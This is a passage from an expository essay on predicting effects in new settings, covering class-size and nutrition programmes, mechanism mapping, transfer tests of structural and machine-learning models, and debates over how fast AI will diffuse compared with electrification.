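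The numbers also make it less likely that weak teachers cancelled the whole benefit. The share of teachers without full credentials rose by 10.7 percentage points. If smaller classes helped every pupil equally, each of these teachers would have had to set their pupils back by more than nine times that gain to cancel the average benefit across the state. Credentials may understate the problem, because many fully qualified teachers were also new. But the additional teachers made up only about 32 per cent of the workforce after three years, so even if all of them were worse than the existing staff, their pupils would have had to lose about three times the gain. The shortage probably reduced the benefit, especially in poor districts, but it is a less convincing explanation for a complete failure.

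Thompson's paper breaks the policy into a chain:

smaller classes → less time spent keeping order → more individual attention → teaching better suited to each child → higher scores

Inexperienced teachers could break the first link if they struggle to keep order even in a small class. But Bohrnstedt and Stecher report that third-grade teachers with small classes described fewer behaviour problems and more individual attention than teachers with large classes did. These are teachers' own reports, and the averages could hide problems in the poorest schools, but they suggest that the early links held and that any break is more likely to be later in the chain.

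### Tamil Nadu's nutrition programme in Bangladesh

The Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave poor mothers and young children extra food, along with health care and advice on nutrition, and weighed the children every month. Howick and colleagues report that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. Bangladesh then set up a similar project, but independent reviewers found little reason to believe that it had any effect.

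Hardie and Cartwright explain the difference by who controls a family's food. In Tamil Nadu it was the mother, whom the programme had taught about nutrition, while in Bangladesh it was the mother-in-law, who had missed the lessons and might give the food to her sons. But the evaluator Howard White, whom Howick and colleagues quote, says that men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and that mothers-in-law run the women's side of the household in the sizeable minority of families where they live with their sons' wives. Families also used the extra food to replace meals instead of adding to them. So the mother-in-law, who features in most retellings, can be only part of the explanation.

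Unlike California's shortage of teachers, these customs existed before the project began. Thinking about the Tamil Nadu programme would not have revealed them, but they were easy to discover by asking a few families who buys the food and who decides who eats it. The project copied the finished programme but left out the intensive analysis that had preceded its design, to which *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver 2002) partly attributes that programme's success.

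Hardie and Cartwright recommend two kinds of search. In a horizontal search, the analyst looks for the other conditions that the cause needs, such as teachers and classrooms. In a vertical search, the analyst looks for a more general description of what worked. Giving food and advice to the mother worked in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. "Give food and advice to whoever controls the family's food" also describes the success in Tamil Nadu, and would have led to a different project in Bangladesh. Like the coarse variables discussed earlier, a description can also be too vague. "Give help to the right person" would fit every success but would be no use in planning a new project.

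A later nutrition programme in Bangladesh did involve husbands and mothers-in-law. Its researchers reported an impact, according to The Communication Initiative, a website that summarises development projects. This fits the diagnosis but does not confirm it, because the researchers also credited good service and wide coverage.

### Mapping a mechanism

The political scientist Martin Williams has turned this kind of comparison into a procedure called mechanism mapping. The analyst writes the policy's chain of steps in one column, the conditions that each step needs in the next, and the actual conditions in the target in a third. Where the last two columns disagree, the policy needs to change or the analyst should expect less from it. A map for the Bangladesh project, drawn up before it began, might have looked like this:

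| Step | What it needs | How to check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers collect food and hear advice | Centres within reach, and staff who turn up | Visit villages and existing clinics |
| Mothers act on the advice | Mothers decide what their children eat | Ask who shops and who shares out meals |
| Children eat more | Families add the food to normal meals | Record meals before and after a small delivery |
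| Children grow better | Illness does not cancel the benefit | Measure rates of diarrhoea and worms |

The project seems to have failed at the second and third steps. The fourth was less of a worry, since children's bodies probably respond to food in much the same way in both places.

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster propose a similar test for development programmes, consisting of four questions. What is the step-by-step theory behind the programme? Are the conditions that the theory needs present locally? How strong is the evidence that people generally change their behaviour in the way the theory requires? Can the local organisation carry the programme out? The evidence on behaviour may come from many countries and from quite different programmes, but the answers about conditions and delivery have to be local. An analyst who separates the questions this way does not need an earlier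 trial of the same programme in a similar place.

The same procedure works for a historical technology. Firms might buy the machine, rebuild their work around it and then produce more, and the analyst would list what each step needed at the time. For a future target, some entries in the third column will be forecasts, and the analyst should mark them as such.

### What a checklist can miss

A forecast can be wrong even when every step in the expected mechanism occurs, because the cause also has effects outside that mechanism. Trott quotes an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, including the landless poor who worked for wages. But farmers had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and landowners found it better to rent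 combine harvesters than to hire labourers, which hurt wages. The landowners also no longer needed the villagers' goodwill, so they had less reason to hold feasts, pay bonuses or make allowances for bad harvests.

A map with the steps "water, second crop, more income" would have passed every check when the project started. Steel calls such projects structure-altering interventions, because they change the mechanisms people rely on to predict their effects. Lucas's critique of economic forecasting concerns the same problem.

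A correction to the plan can also set off a countervailing mechanism. Howick and colleagues imagine consultants who correctly identify the problem in Bangladesh and arrange for the food to go directly to mothers, out of reach of husbands and mothers-in-law. These relatives might resent the change and turn on the mothers and children, which would make matters worse even though the consultants had fixed the original problem.

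Analysts can miss a support factor that was present everywhere in the source, because they can't compare results with and without it. All the schools in Tennessee could find enough teachers, so nothing in the data indicated that this mattered. An analyst can usually spot a factor that was present in only some parts of the source, because the results will differ between them. Studying several sources therefore helps if at least one of them lacked the condition.

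Hardie and Cartwright suggest a premortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has already failed and ask themselves how it happened. This takes little effort, and it might well have led somebody in California to ask about teachers. But it can reveal only dangers that someone in the room can imagine.

Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment gradually and adjusting it as results come in. In California, this would also have given colleges time to train more teachers. A small pilot alone would have been less useful, because a few dozen schools could have hired enough qualified staff, as Tennessee's did. The shortage would have appeared only when every school in the state began hiring at once.

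## Tests of whether causal and structural models predict new settings better

Working out a mechanism takes much effort, and a forecaster might do just as well by extending a simple historical pattern or fitting a flexible algorithm to all the available data. Researchers have tested this by predicting what would happen in a new setting and comparing the predictions with what did. Some tests involve structural economic models, which describe how people choose under constraints such as prices, wages and travel times. The modeller assumes that people's preferences stay fixed when the constraints change, which is the usual answer to Lucas's critique.

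### A railway that had not opened

The best-known success is a pre-opening forecast of how many commuters would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco. Daniel McFadden, the economist who led the project, describes it in Access Magazine. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. These models gave little guidance on demand for a new kind of transport, so McFadden modelled the choices of individual travellers. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of trips to work. In 1975 it carried 6.2 per cent. The official 1973 forecast was about 15 per cent.

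In a model of this kind, each way of travelling has a score V, which falls as its cost and its riding, walking and waiting times rise. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

where the sum covers all the options open to that commuter. To add a railway, the analyst calculates its score from the fares and timetable and puts another term in the sum. Heckman's example of college enrolment used the same strategy for an untried intervention. No commuter had used BART, but costs and travel times had varied among cars and buses, and the analyst assumes that they affect the choice of a train in the same way.

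Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, tested such a model in more detail. He fitted it to the travel choices 771 workers made before BART opened, then compared its predictions with workers' choices in a later survey. The 6.3 per cent forecast came from a different run.

| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
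| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Bus only | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |

The model predicted nearly twice as many BART commuters as there were. It predicted about twelve times too many people walking to the station and too few driving there, but the shortfall in drivers was much too small to offset the excess of walkers.

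McFadden's own forecast had the same kind of errors, and he concedes in Access Magazine that it was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". His team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. These errors offset each other, so the total was nearly perfect, but anyone using the model to plan station car parks would probably have made them too small.

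Train looked for the cause of his model's errors. One possible cause was the formula, which can overstate demand for a new option that closely resembles an old one. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company paints some of its buses blue, the formula treats the blue bus as a new option with the same score as the red bus. It then predicts that only a third of commuters will drive. But two models without this flaw still overpredicted public transport use by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original, so the formula explains only part of the error.

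Walking to BART also seems to have had some drawback that the model left out. When Train refitted the model to data from after the opening, this option was less attractive than its cost and travel time implied. He checked whether commuters disliked walking to a station more than walking to a bus stop, and found no significant difference. When he removed the option, the predictions for the other two ways of using BART were correct to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

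The remaining problem was bad data about the target. To describe the buses of 1975, analysts started from a simulation of the network planned for 1980. They deleted the lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the nearest stop, which made buses look too convenient. Even a perfect model of commuters' choices would have given the wrong answer with these inputs.

The BART forecast is weaker evidence for structural models than its fame suggests, because it was only one forecast and the forecast it was compared with came from a rough gravity model with, in McFadden's words, "a dollop of BART boosterism".

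### New people and new gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran a similar test on many cases at once. They collected data from 44 subject pools, which are groups of people who had taken part in experiments on risk. Each person named the certain sum they considered just as good as a gamble with two possible prizes, and did this for several gambles. Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one pool, used it to predict the answers in another, and called the resulting error the transfer error. Because some pools are harder to predict than others, they also divided this error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the target pool itself. A normalised transfer error of 1 is therefore about as good as possible, and 2 means the error is twice that smallest error.

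One of the economic models was expected utility, which uses a single number for how much people dislike risk. Another was cumulative prospect theory, which uses four numbers and allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. These models were compared with two "black box" algorithms that assume no economic structure. One, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the gambles into groups and predicts the average answer for each group.

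Within a pool, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's. The order changed when the models were transferred between pools. The random forest often transferred well, but its worst errors were much larger than prospect theory's. Its normalised transfer error ranged from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 6.42 at the 95th, compared with 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

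The economic models did better than the forest only when the target contained new gambles. Thirty of the pools came from a single study in which nearly everyone considered the same 27 gambles, and among these pools, where only the people were new, all the methods had about the same transfer error. This suggests that the forest did not do worse because its flexibility let it learn quirks of one group of people that do not apply to the next.

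An example from the paper helps explain why. Suppose someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fitted to that one answer predicts $3 for every gamble, even one that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, which no sensible person would sell for less than $10. Expected utility fits the first answer if the utility of money is roughly its 0.58th power, and the same curve gives a value of about $10.90 for the second gamble. The curve can be applied to gambles that nobody in the source considered, whereas the tree has no basis for predictions beyond the gambles it was fitted to.

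The economic models' lead shrank when Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to three pools instead of one, so the random forest did worse partly because its training data covered too few kinds of gamble. Participants in all the pools also answered much the same type of experimental question. The result supports using structural models to extrapolate from some gambles to others, but it doesn't show whether they would do as well with choices less neatly defined than these gambles.

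### From Mexico to Morocco

*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the transport problem than these two tests because it starts from a measured causal effect. In Mexico and in Morocco, experimenters had offered randomly selected families cash if their children attended school. Gechter and colleagues applied several methods to the full Mexican results and data on some of the Moroccan families who had received nothing. They used each method to recommend which Moroccan children should be eligible for the money, then used the results of the Moroccan experiment to evaluate the recommendations.

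A method had to find children whose enrolment would rise enough to justify the cost. This is hard because the government also pays for children who would have enrolled anyway. Among 14-year-old boys in Mexico, the programme raised enrolment from 60 to 74 per cent. Gechter and colleagues set the cost for this age at 15 per cent of the value of each enrolment. Paying for the 74 per cent who enrol therefore costs the equivalent of 11 percentage points of enrolment, which leaves a net gain of 3. Among 10-year-old boys, enrolment rose only from 96 to 97 per cent, so the programme's cost far exceeded its benefit.

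The simplest method predicted that Moroccan children would respond exactly as Mexican children of the same age and sex had. A random forest also used characteristics such as parents' education and family size. For the other two methods, Gechter and colleagues fitted structural models to the untreated Moroccan families. Both models rely on the fact that a grant for attending school changes a family's options in the same way as lowering the child's wage and raising the rest of the family's income. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and its child could earn 30 more. With a grant of 10, the family has 110 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice without a grant. An analyst can therefore use families of the second kind to predict how the first will respond. The static model covers only the current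 year, while the dynamic model also includes the later value of schooling.

| Recommendation | Share of children eligible | Net benefit compared with the age-and-sex rule, in points of enrolment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-and-sex rule | 13–15% | 0 | – |
| Dynamic structural model | 0.1% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 38% | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| Static structural model | 45% | −4.6 | 0.9 |
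| Pay for every child | 100% | −6.5 | 1.0 |

No method beat the simple rule. Gechter and colleagues think that the random forest learned patterns peculiar to the Mexican programme, a problem they call "contextual overfitting". The static model overestimated the effects of the grant, perhaps because its statistical component was too flexible.

The dynamic model did about as well as the simple rule by recommending that almost nobody receive the money. Paying nobody was a reasonable policy, since the programme was barely worth its cost for any group of children. But the result does not show that the model can identify which children would benefit, because it selected almost none.

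In this study, the static structural model did worse than the random forest, and the dynamic one did better only by recommending almost no payments. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, therefore overstates the result by citing it as evidence that structural models give better recommendations in new contexts than black-box methods do. The comparison was also uneven, because the structural models relied on Moroccan data and the other two methods on Mexican effects. Gechter and colleagues call their results preliminary because they cover only one pair of countries out of the seven settings for which they had data. So far, the study mostly suggests that more sophisticated methods can transfer worse.

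### Sixteen tasks in which causes did not help

Machine-learning researchers make a similar case for mechanisms, called invariant prediction. If the equation that produces an outcome is the same everywhere, a rule that predicts the outcome from all its direct causes should work equally well everywhere, however much the causes vary. A rule that also uses the outcome's effects may fail when the process that produces those effects changes. In theory, the rule based on causes has the smallest possible worst-case error across the settings that interventions on variables other than the outcome could create.

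Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied this question using 16 prediction tasks, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could fit a rule in some domains and test it in another. For each task they made a strict list of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect, and a longer list of "arguably causal" features. They compared rules that used each list with rules that used every available feature.

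In all 16 tasks, the rules that used every feature were the most accurate in both old and new domains, allowing for statistical error. Their accuracy also did not drop more between domains than that of the other rules. Five of the tasks included features that were probably effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. Adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five, although the theory gives reasons to distrust them.

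Nastl and Hardt tested several methods designed to find invariant relations on the eight tasks with enough domains. None did better than an ordinary algorithm that used the arguably causal features. They also tried invariant causal prediction, which looks for sets of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every source domain and keeps only the features that all these sets share. It found any causes in only one of the six tasks where they tried it.

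These results seriously challenge the assumption that causal knowledge automatically improves prediction, but the strict lists severely limited the rules based on them. The diabetes list included education and past smoking but not obesity or exercise, because people with diabetes may change their habits. In two hospital tasks, the strict list had five features out of 7,491. In seven of the 16 tasks, the rules based on the strict list did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the tests don't refute the theory, which requires all the direct causes. They argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that advocates of causal methods should find real datasets where the methods work.

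One result is an exception to the theory. Rules for predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly transferred better without the feature that recorded which skill a question tested, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

### Hidden causes that differ between places

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, suggest as an explanation that the domains differ in some hidden factor that affects both the recorded features and the outcome. The relation between the recorded causes and the outcome then changes between domains, even though the underlying mechanism does not. A feature that is not a cause can help prediction because it contains information about the hidden factor.

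Suppose factories in a region with good roads have one or two machines and produce 11 or 12 units. In a region with bad roads, factories buy more machines to make up for late deliveries, so they have four or five machines and produce 4 or 5 units. In both regions, an extra machine adds one unit. But an analyst who pools the regions and knows nothing about the roads will fit a line that falls by two units for each extra machine. Reddy and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in a simulation, and several methods designed to transfer well also got the direction wrong. Adding summaries of each domain, such as the average value of the feature, corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

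In the factory example, spending on lorry repairs could serve as the proxy. This spending does not affect output, but it is higher where the roads are bad, so it would help to predict output in a third region. An analyst who used only causes as predictors would discard this information.

Reddy and colleagues reported average accuracies for several algorithms in slides presented at a conference in 2026. With boosted decision trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.9 per cent using the strictly causal features, 76.7 using the arguably causal ones and 77.0 using all features. A standard neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8 per cent) than with all features (73.3). Most of the advantage that Nastl and Hardt found may therefore come from features that are plausible causes. These figures do not prove that hidden factors are responsible, because the strict lists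 also left out real causes, and restoring a missing cause would improve accuracy too.

A proxy for a hidden factor, such as years of schooling for skill, is reliable only while its link to that factor lasts. An analyst who uses a proxy therefore replaces one assumption about what stays the same with another.

### When a few observations of the target are available

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out when causal knowledge should help a forecaster who has plenty of data from the source and the outcomes of a few cases in the target.

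In their main example, the outcome Y is the sum of two causes and some random noise. There are also two symptoms, each equal to Y plus noise of its own. All the noise terms have variance 1, so the causes together give one estimate of Y and each symptom gives another, all equally accurate. The best rule in the source averages the three estimates and has an average squared error of 1/3. Now suppose that in the target one symptom reads too high by an amount t. The average of the three is then too high by t/3, and the squared error becomes

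1/3 + t²/9

| Features in the rule | Error if t = 0 | Error if t = 1 | Error if t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

For small shifts, the best rule uses all the features, as in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Once t exceeds about 1.2, the best rule leaves out the unstable symptom. The rule that uses only the causes is never the best, though its error is the same however large the shift. The important property of a feature is how stable its relation to the outcome is, and an effect of the outcome can be as stable as a cause.

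Finding the stable features from source data alone can be impossible. Suppose an outcome has two causes, and two source domains differ only in the first. Invariant causal prediction then identifies the first cause but not the second, because the second never shifted and comparing the sources cannot show that it matters. If the second cause shifts in the target, the resulting rule can be wrong by any amount. The same problem arises with support factors that were present everywhere in the source.

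Kostin and colleagues therefore keep several candidate rules and use the target cases to eliminate the bad ones. The number of cases needed to tell a good rule from a bad one is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the target. At t = 3, the rule that uses everything has an error 0.83 higher than the best rule's. At t = 1.3 the difference is only 0.02, so the forecaster needs about forty times as many cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that with too few target cases, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better rule, even with unlimited source data. It will sometimes lose an amount comparable to Δ, but this loss is small when the rules are hard to tell apart.

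Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list of candidate feature sets. In simulations with four target cases and a medium-sized shift, the algorithm did worse than the best stable rule, and the gap was generally larger when it started from a longer list. With eight cases, the gap was considerably smaller. With large shifts, even an algorithm that started from every possible set of features found the stable rule.

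The proofs apply to linear models and require the number of target cases to grow with the number of features. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others in real data, no set of genes passed the test for invariance. They therefore had to start from all 512 possible sets, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

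The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of prediction. Nastl and Hardt's tasks all involved predicting an outcome when nobody intervenes. They used health insurance as a feature for predicting diabetes because people with diabetes have more reason to get it. An insurer could reasonably use that feature to guess who has the disease, but a government that used the same correlation to predict the effect of insuring everybody would wrongly conclude that insurance causes diabetes.

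The proxy in the factory example has the same weakness. If a government paid for new lorries, repair bills would fall and the rule would predict higher output, although the roads would be no better. Similarly, language skill in the Los Angeles trial might help predict who recovers, but adjusting for it gave the wrong effect in New York. So even if using all available features gives the best forecast of an outcome, that is no reason to use them all when forecasting what a new policy or machine will do.

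The size of the shift also matters. Nastl and Hardt tested predictions across real but fairly similar places and groups, and in their simulations causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. The economic models of risky choice had an advantage only when the gambles were new. Both findings fit Kostin and colleagues' example, in which the extra features help until the shift becomes large.

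Even when the shift is large, a structural model may not predict better. The BART model extrapolated well for people who drove to the station and very badly for people who walked there, apparently because it left out something about walking to BART. A structural model can forecast beyond the observed range of a variable it includes, but it can't account for a change in something it omits. This reconciliation is also partly guesswork. The obvious test would be to vary both the kind of prediction and the size of the shift on real data, and none of these studies did that.

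### How far the tests resemble an unprecedented technology

Of these cases, BART is the closest to a technology that nobody has used, but it was a train with fares and a timetable, and it opened in the region where McFadden's team had interviewed commuters a couple of years before. It carried about one commuter in sixteen, too few to transform the local economy. If AI did most intellectual work, it could change wages, prices and the number of people who commute, and the model would have to predict those changes too.

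The tests with many cases are less similar. Andrews and colleagues can estimate how badly a model might fail in a new pool because they assume that it comes from the same distribution as the others. They point out that forecasts like McFadden's probably violate this assumption, since the period after a change differs systematically from the period before it. Their method could still work with a collection of past forecasts for comparable changes, each paired with its result. But it would need quite a lot of them. Suppose a researcher has n past cases, fits the model to one at a time and records its errors on the others. By their formula, the error in a new case falls between the smallest and largest of these with a probability of at least

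(n − 3) / (n + 1)

This is 91 per cent with 44 subject pools but only 33 per cent with five major technologies. If some kinds of case could also be twice or half as likely to arise now as in the past, five technologies give no guarantee.

Kostin and colleagues' approach is the easiest to adapt, because a forecaster can keep several accounts of how AI will benefit adopters and use early results to eliminate some of them. Suppose one account implies that 20 per cent of adopters will gain within two years, and another implies 70 per cent. If the forecaster samples ten firms and picks the second account when at least five gain, the choice will be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, whichever account is true. If the accounts imply 40 and 45 per cent, the same reliability requires a sample of about a thousand firms. These figures assume a random sample, which early adopters seldom are. No number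 of early results can distinguish between accounts that differ only in their predictions about much more capable systems.

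## Diffusion: what slowed past technologies and whether it slows AI

Most arguments that AI will take decades to pay off go back to electrification, which has appeared so far mainly with invented numbers. The real delay had several causes, and AI may share some of them but not others. It helps to split the route from an invention to its economic effect into steps:

method → product → adoption → reorganisation → output

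Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, firms reorganise their work around them, and output rises. Adoption figures often mix up access and use. Someone who could open a chatbot today has access to it, but output depends more on whether they use it and for how many hours a week.

### Electric motors in steam factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations within a few years. But in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share didn't pass one half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed, about forty years after the first power stations. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity.

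In David's account, which History News Network retells, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove a whole production line through belts. The belts all ran at the same speed, and builders stacked several floors around the engine to keep the machines near it. A machine's position depended more on the power source than on the order of the work.

The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this layout. They removed the steam engine, connected a motor to the same shafts and belts, and gained little. Much larger gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so builders could make the buildings lighter and single-storey, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity saved energy, but that the rise in output per unit of capital and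 labour was more important.

David's main explanation for why owners were slow to adopt the better layout is that their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs 70 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost 50 a year to run plus 30 a year to repay the cost of building it. An owner whose steam factory is in good order keeps it, because 70 is less than 80. An owner whose factory has worn out has to build a new one. If a new steam factory would also cost 30 a year to repay, its total would be 100 a year, so the owner builds an electric one for 80. Owners therefore switch only as their old buildings wear out, even if everyone agrees that electric factories are better. If buildings last forty years and their ages are evenly spread, half the factories still run on steam after twenty years.

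The delay in this example depends on the size of the gain. If an electric factory cost only 35 a year to run, the total would be 65, and every owner would rebuild at once. The forty-year delay therefore comes from durable buildings and an improvement too small to justify scrapping them, not from a fixed property of general-purpose technologies. Either condition could be different for AI.

David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, also warned that the transition from one technology to the next depends on contingent events and on what came before. The American productivity surge of the 1920s came partly from electric motors, but also from new management methods and the economic conditions of that decade.

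In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry that accounts for 2 per cent of output doubles its production, total output rises by only 2 per cent. Employers also had to move workers into factories to use steam, and firms later had to reorganise their administration to use computers. Kishtainy notes that computers brought gains faster than steam did, and suggests that AI may also be faster than earlier general-purpose technologies.

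### Average lags, and why they have shortened

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely across technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States because it includes countries that received a technology generations after its inventors did. It also measures the time until a country adopts a technology, whereas David's forty years run until the technology raised productivity, so the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

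The shortening of the lags is more relevant, but a technology invented thirty years ago can't yet have a fifty-year lag. Unless the estimates correct for this, recent technologies may look fast partly because the slowest countries are still missing from the data.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, divide the time from a technology's breakthrough to its mass standard into stages. They count fourteen years from the breakthrough in electricity to the first usable product, a transmission line from Niagara in 1896, and about six years each for computing and AI. By their dates, AI then took about four years to go from first usable product to mass standard, the same as the PC. But these dates involve judgement. For example, they treat GPT-2, a 2019 language model that few people outside research ever used, as AI's first usable product.

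### Broad skills and national gains

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than from inventing it first (interview in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, 2022).

Ding's main example is machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and made very sophisticated tools. But American firms used machine tools in far more industries, to make standardised parts that fitted any copy of a product. Ding attributes this wider use to the supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. The Morrill Act created universities in every state, and within a few decades the country went from fewer than 20 universities to more than 100, many with technical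 training programmes. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they focused on theory and had weak links to industry.

Ding adds that if AI follows the same pattern, its effect on national productivity may take four decades to appear. His evidence for this timing is weaker than his evidence about who gains, because it rests on a handful of industrial revolutions. His mechanism also has a support factor that may be changing. Each industry needed people who could adapt machine tools to its work. Firms need such people for AI too if they have to build their own systems around it, but they need fewer if an office manager can explain the job to the AI in ordinary English.

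### The case that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will transform the economy over decades. They expect large changes and compare AI to electricity. They argue that most of what slows AI's impact lies outside the AI systems, so better systems will not remove it.

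Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, describes what limits the speed of every step. Research slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas. Products have to be reliable as well as capable, and developers often have to learn from real use, which can take much longer than learning in simulation. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of road tests small enough to be safe.

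Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for and when to distrust it. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods several decades old. The last step requires changes to organisations, laws and customs, and they cite the electric factory as an example.

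Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", and they are not impressed by announcements of enormous user numbers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models to its users, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

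That last example also supports the other side. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Users no longer had to learn when to select a thinking model, so at least some of the delay came from bad design, which a company can fix much faster than people change their habits.

### Replies from those who expect fast diffusion

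The best-known opponent of this view is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human abilities. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion just types in a question. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

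Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is too large to be chance, and the two figures probably come from asking different doctors different questions. Neither figure measures how often doctors consult a chatbot or how often its answer changes the treatment.

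Whether aggressive adopters set the pace depends on which outcome is being forecast. If 1 per cent of equally large firms increase their output tenfold and the rest stay the same, total output rises by only 9 per cent, at least until the leaders take business from the others. But the *AI 2027* argument relies mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, so it does not require the average firm to adopt AI quickly. If AI companies can use their own systems to build better ones, slow adoption by hospitals will not hold up those improvements. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories and robots face higher barriers.

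Another reply is that AI might help with reorganisation, the step that delayed electrification. An AI agent might redesign the work of an office, which a motor could not do for a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the Princeton essay, similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure the job. If so, reorganisation would happen through a different mechanism, and we cannot use the record of electrification to estimate how long it will take.

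*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to any comparison with electricity on the grounds that earlier technologies assisted human thought, while AI imitates it. That difference is real, but we can't draw conclusions about the speed of diffusion from it without showing which step it affects. Its author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion.

The AI Futures Project also questions whether learning from real use has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI systems that learned as efficiently as people would not need twenty years of road tests. This seems right about learning, but a regulator also needs evidence that the cars are safe. Suppose human drivers have one serious accident per million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine is no worse, the regulator needs about three million miles without a serious accident,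 however quickly the machine learned. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day could cover that in a month, so the delay depends on how many unproven cars a city will accept on its roads.

### What the two sides agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even self-improving AI would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. They point to American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in not modernising. In a footnote they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do come to improve themselves.

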